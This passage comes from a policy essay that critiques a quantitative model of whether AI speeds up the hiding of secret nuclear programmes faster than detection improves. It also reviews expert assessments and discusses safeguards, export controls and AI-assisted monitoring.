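The first term sets the minimum chance of detection at 10 per cent, on the reasoning that monitoring might always turn something up. The chance then rises very steeply as the detection score increases relative to the hiding score. It is 12 per cent when hiding leads by 10 points, 55 per cent when the scores are equal and 98 per cent when detection leads by 10.

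The last input is how often states start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog give each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one in any year, which makes 0.05 attempts a year, or one every twenty years. As a check, they count four secret programmes that came to light after 1991. Leaving out the two that began before then gives a rate of 0.06 a year. The count includes only discovered programmes, so the true rate may have been higher.

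### Scenarios and results

The scenarios differ in how fast hiding improves. In *Limited AI*, models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and hiding initially doubles about every three years, in line with the spread of technologies such as 3D printing. In *Disruptive AI*, it doubles every 25 months, the interval between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. In *Transformative AI*, it doubles every seven months, a rate that some AI capabilities have reached.

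Allison and Herzog run each scenario with ordinary detection and with a "moonshot". The moonshot is an early investment that adds 12 points after one year, 10 after three and 10 after six, and makes detection more sensitive to the index. They also consider bolder states, which make up to four times as many attempts once hiding is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

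| Scenario | Growth rate g | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, bolder states | Moonshot, bolder states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

They conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI advances at a moderate pace. If it advances very fast, they think governments would achieve more by controlling the enabling technology (for example, by restricting access to powerful models) and reducing states' reasons for wanting a weapon.

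### How the growth rate determines the result

A simple case shows where these percentages come from. Between years three and seven, detection stands at 55. Setting P(t) equal to 55 and solving for t gives the date when hiding overtakes it:

t = 1.44 / g.

That is 6.3 years in Limited AI and 4.4 years in Disruptive AI. In Transformative AI, hiding passes detection after 1.1 years, before the first upgrade arrives.

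Before the overtaking date, others detect nearly every attempt. Afterwards they miss about 90 per cent. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is therefore roughly

R ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × (10 − t).

This shortcut gives R values of 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 for the three scenarios, and the full model gives 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R), so an R of 0.40 means a 33 per cent chance. With ordinary detection and a constant rate of attempts, R therefore depends almost entirely on when hiding overtakes detection.

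The same calculation makes the moonshot look less decisive. In Limited AI, hiding would still overtake detection after 10.3 years, but the moonshot seems to remove the risk because the model stops about four months earlier. Over fifteen years, with no further upgrades, the chance of an undetected attempt would be about 19 per cent. The moonshot delays the overtaking date by about four years in Limited AI, nearly three in Disruptive AI and four months in Transformative AI.

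Allison and Herzog describe their results as stable when the starting gap changes by up to 20 per cent. The order of the scenarios may be stable, but the size of the risk is not. If detection started at 56 instead of 50, R in Limited AI would fall from 0.17 to about 0.11. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their formula it would cut the risk by only about 6 per cent, because the share of undetected attempts would fall from 90 to 85 per cent.

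### The assumptions behind it

The most important assumption is that faster AI speeds up hiding but not detection, which improves through upgrades of fixed size on fixed dates. If detection instead followed the same S-curve as hiding, growing at the same rate from its starting score of 50, hiding would never overtake it, although detection's lead would shrink as both approached the ceiling.

The growth rates are based on the spread of 3D printing and the dates of model releases, neither of which measures how well anyone can hide an enrichment plant. AI has already passed the plateau in Limited AI, at least in mathematics, but that doesn't mean hiding has improved at the same pace. In software, a large gain in coding produced a much smaller gain in releases, and a nuclear programme has many more physical stages than a software release.

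Two simplifications in the model probably make the risk look too high. It gives each attempt a single chance of detection, although a real programme takes years. If the minimum 10 per cent chance applied each year, the chance of detecting a five-year programme would be 41 per cent even under the worst conditions for detection. The model also has no term for technical failure. Hymans found that many nuclear programmes have failed, so an attempt that escapes detection may well fail to produce a bomb.

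The smooth curve may be wrong in the other direction. A process innovation that allowed a much smaller plant could raise the hiding score abruptly, without the gradual rise that might prompt governments to act. The model can show what happens if many technologies slowly improve together, but it is of little use for studying the effect of one important discovery.

### What specialists expect

Three recent assessments asked people who work on these weapons, or on AI, what they expect. Only one of them dealt mainly with proliferation.

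*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), published by NTI in November 2025, reports interviews with 32 senior specialists in nuclear security and technology. Most of the study's six questions concerned the risk that someone will use existing nuclear weapons. Shaw, Williams and colleagues reported the range of answers without seeking a consensus, and chose not to focus on how AI could help less capable actors. Several interviewees still raised secret uranium enrichment. They worried that AI could make specialised know-how easier to obtain and could also aid process innovation by speeding up the search for new methods. But interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and sustain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

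*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026) addressed proliferation directly. This year-long study by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, funded by an American defence agency, included a literature review, interviews with specialists, a survey of about 150 questions and a workshop. Most core questions drew between 17 and 53 answers, mainly from people in the United States and allied countries. Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", and expected it to help actors who already have expertise and money much more than beginners. For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka expect gains in efficiency but think the need for material, infrastructure and practical experience will remain.

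They also ask why anyone seeking such a weapon would want AI's help. Many of the technical problems were solved decades ago, and most groups have preferred methods they knew to untested ones. This is a good reason to doubt that every new capability will be used. It is less persuasive for a state that has a workable method but fears detection, or for a group that cannot afford any existing method. Either might accept the risks of a new process because existing ones do not meet its needs.

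Bajema and Zarka's other main argument is that AI needs relevant data, which in this field is scarce or classified. This shortage is a serious obstacle for systems that learn to recognise patterns in past results, but less of one where a model can reason from established theory, as in mathematics, or learn from new experiments, as GPT-5 did when it improved the procedure for copying DNA.

FAS's *Converging Risks* (May 2026) draws on six roundtables and a series of briefings, with more than 300 participants from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. FAS did not seek consensus, and participants disagreed about whether AI is overhyped, a powerful but ordinary technology, or a step towards systems that people may be unable to control. FAS concludes that AI mainly strengthens abilities that actors already have, and is unlikely to let non-state actors build advanced nuclear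 weapons in the near term. The nuclear roundtable was about command systems and stability between nuclear powers, so FAS's view on acquiring nuclear weapons is based on less discussion than the number of participants suggests.

The three assessments agree that material and organisation remain serious obstacles. Their agreement is some evidence, but it comes from a small field. James Acton, who studied the licensing of laser enrichment, took part in both the NTI and FAS projects, and NTI also interviewed Scott Kemp. None of the assessments give probabilities for their main conclusions, so it will be hard to check later how accurate they were. Specialists did make numerical forecasts before the Active Site laboratory trial, and they greatly overestimated how many beginners with AI would finish.

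These experts' views may also have changed. NTI held its interviews in 2025, and the Vienna Center's paper is dated September 2025. Bajema and Zarka name developments that would change their assessment, including AI that can do hands-on work through robots and AI that advances science by itself. By late 2026 AI had produced original results in mathematics and cryptography, so the second development has begun in theoretical fields. Robots can run some experiments, but people still have to supervise them and handle materials.

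### Bottlenecks that governments and companies can keep

If a better method weakens a natural bottleneck, nobody can restore the lost difficulty, and prevention depends more on imposed bottlenecks. Governments can strengthen these, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme.

Controls on nuclear materials keep them with known owners. The owners guard and account for them, and governments license exports, so a loss or a suspicious purchase attracts attention. A new enrichment process could make weapons-usable material easier to obtain, but it would still need uranium, which would still be controlled.

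Safeguards rely on inspectors, who visit declared sites, review operating records and use seals and cameras between visits. According to Allison and Herzog, the IAEA aims for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion. Safeguards can also deter diversion, because a government that expects to be found out may decide not to start.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and customers to keep dangerous genetic material from people with no legitimate need for it, while allowing ordinary research to continue. Screening takes place before a digital design is made into physical DNA, so it remains useful even if AI makes design easier.

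Of these controls, only limits on AI models can act before anyone has found a new method, which makes them especially relevant to process innovation. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, offer its most sensitive abilities only to approved users, and protect its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft. These limits resemble what Acton calls "develop and deny". FAS also recommends giving trusted defenders early access to some new capabilities, so that they can prepare before everyone else has them.

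FAS argues for using such measures in layers. In an invented example, if three independent checks each stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in eight would get past all three. Two more checks of the same quality would offset a fourfold rise in attempts, the largest in Allison and Herzog's scenarios above. Real controls share information, budgets and political support, so they are not fully independent, and each extra layer would help less than in this example.

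Imposed bottlenecks also need constant upkeep, unlike natural ones such as the difficulty of separating isotopes. An inspectorate, for example, needs staff, money and the consent of governments. Relying more on imposed bottlenecks therefore means relying more on politics, which is one reason Allison and Herzog, like Kemp before them, give so much weight to reducing states' desire for weapons.

### AI-assisted detection

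AI can strengthen some of these controls as well as weaken natural bottlenecks. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies used machine learning to search public trade records for signs of illicit nuclear commerce. Shaw and colleagues report that automating data preparation saved analysts hundreds of hours and identified twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work. The software helped find 50 new leads in a set of more than four million records.

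A lead still has to be checked, because a search for something very rare produces many false alarms. Suppose that 40 of four million records involve illicit trade, and that software flags 90 per cent of those but also one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 36 illicit records and about 4,000 innocent ones. Analysts would have to check roughly 4,000 records instead of four million, but there would still be more than a hundred false alarms for each real case. Combining trade records with satellite images or other independent evidence could eliminate many of these.

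The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the Earth every day, producing far more images than people could examine. A team outside government, led by Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, compared a North Korean propaganda video with satellite images and found what appeared to be the country's main factory for assembling missile launchers. The team did the painstaking matching by hand, but software may eventually do much of this work.

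Allison and Herzog accept that detection could improve a great deal, but doubt that institutions will adopt the tools in time. Useful software can go unused for years while officials test it, negotiate over sovereignty and protect commercial secrets. Detectors are often specialised products with little funding, whereas companies spend heavily on general-purpose AI for business reasons, and a state with a secret programme can use that AI. FAS's participants also said that AI often seems to advance faster than the institutions responsible for evaluating and governing it.

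This is a fair description of international agencies, but secret weapons programmes are institutions too. Bajema and Zarka expect bureaucracy, and the separation between AI specialists and weapons scientists, to slow states that try to combine the two fields. Montgomery is sceptical for similar reasons. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already in such wide commercial use that most states will have people who can work with it, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. Wide commercial use may solve the problem of finding AI specialists, but it wouldn't remove the fear, secrecy and poor coordination that held back earlier programmes. Detection also benefits from commercial investment, most obviously in satellites. In the model, institutional delay affects only detection and commercial momentum helps only proliferation, but both factors probably apply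 to both sides to some extent.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast hiding improves. Allison and Herzog argue that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. This holds in Transformative AI with ordinary detection, but the gain is tiny. The first upgrade arrives almost two years after hiding has overtaken detection, so doubling it has almost no effect, and bringing it forward by two years delays the overtaking by only about seven weeks. In Disruptive AI, doubling the first upgrade helps more. It delays the overtaking by about six months, while bringing both upgrades forward by two years makes almost no difference.

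Governments do not know which, if either, of these growth rates they face, so they have reason to develop larger upgrades and adopt them faster. Allison and Herzog propose a joint programme of governments, international agencies and technology companies to test new sensors and software and deploy them without waiting for a crisis. They also want inspection agreements to include standing technical bodies that can revise monitoring methods as technology changes. Both proposals would make detection improve more steadily, which would weaken the assumption behind Allison and Herzog's most pessimistic results.
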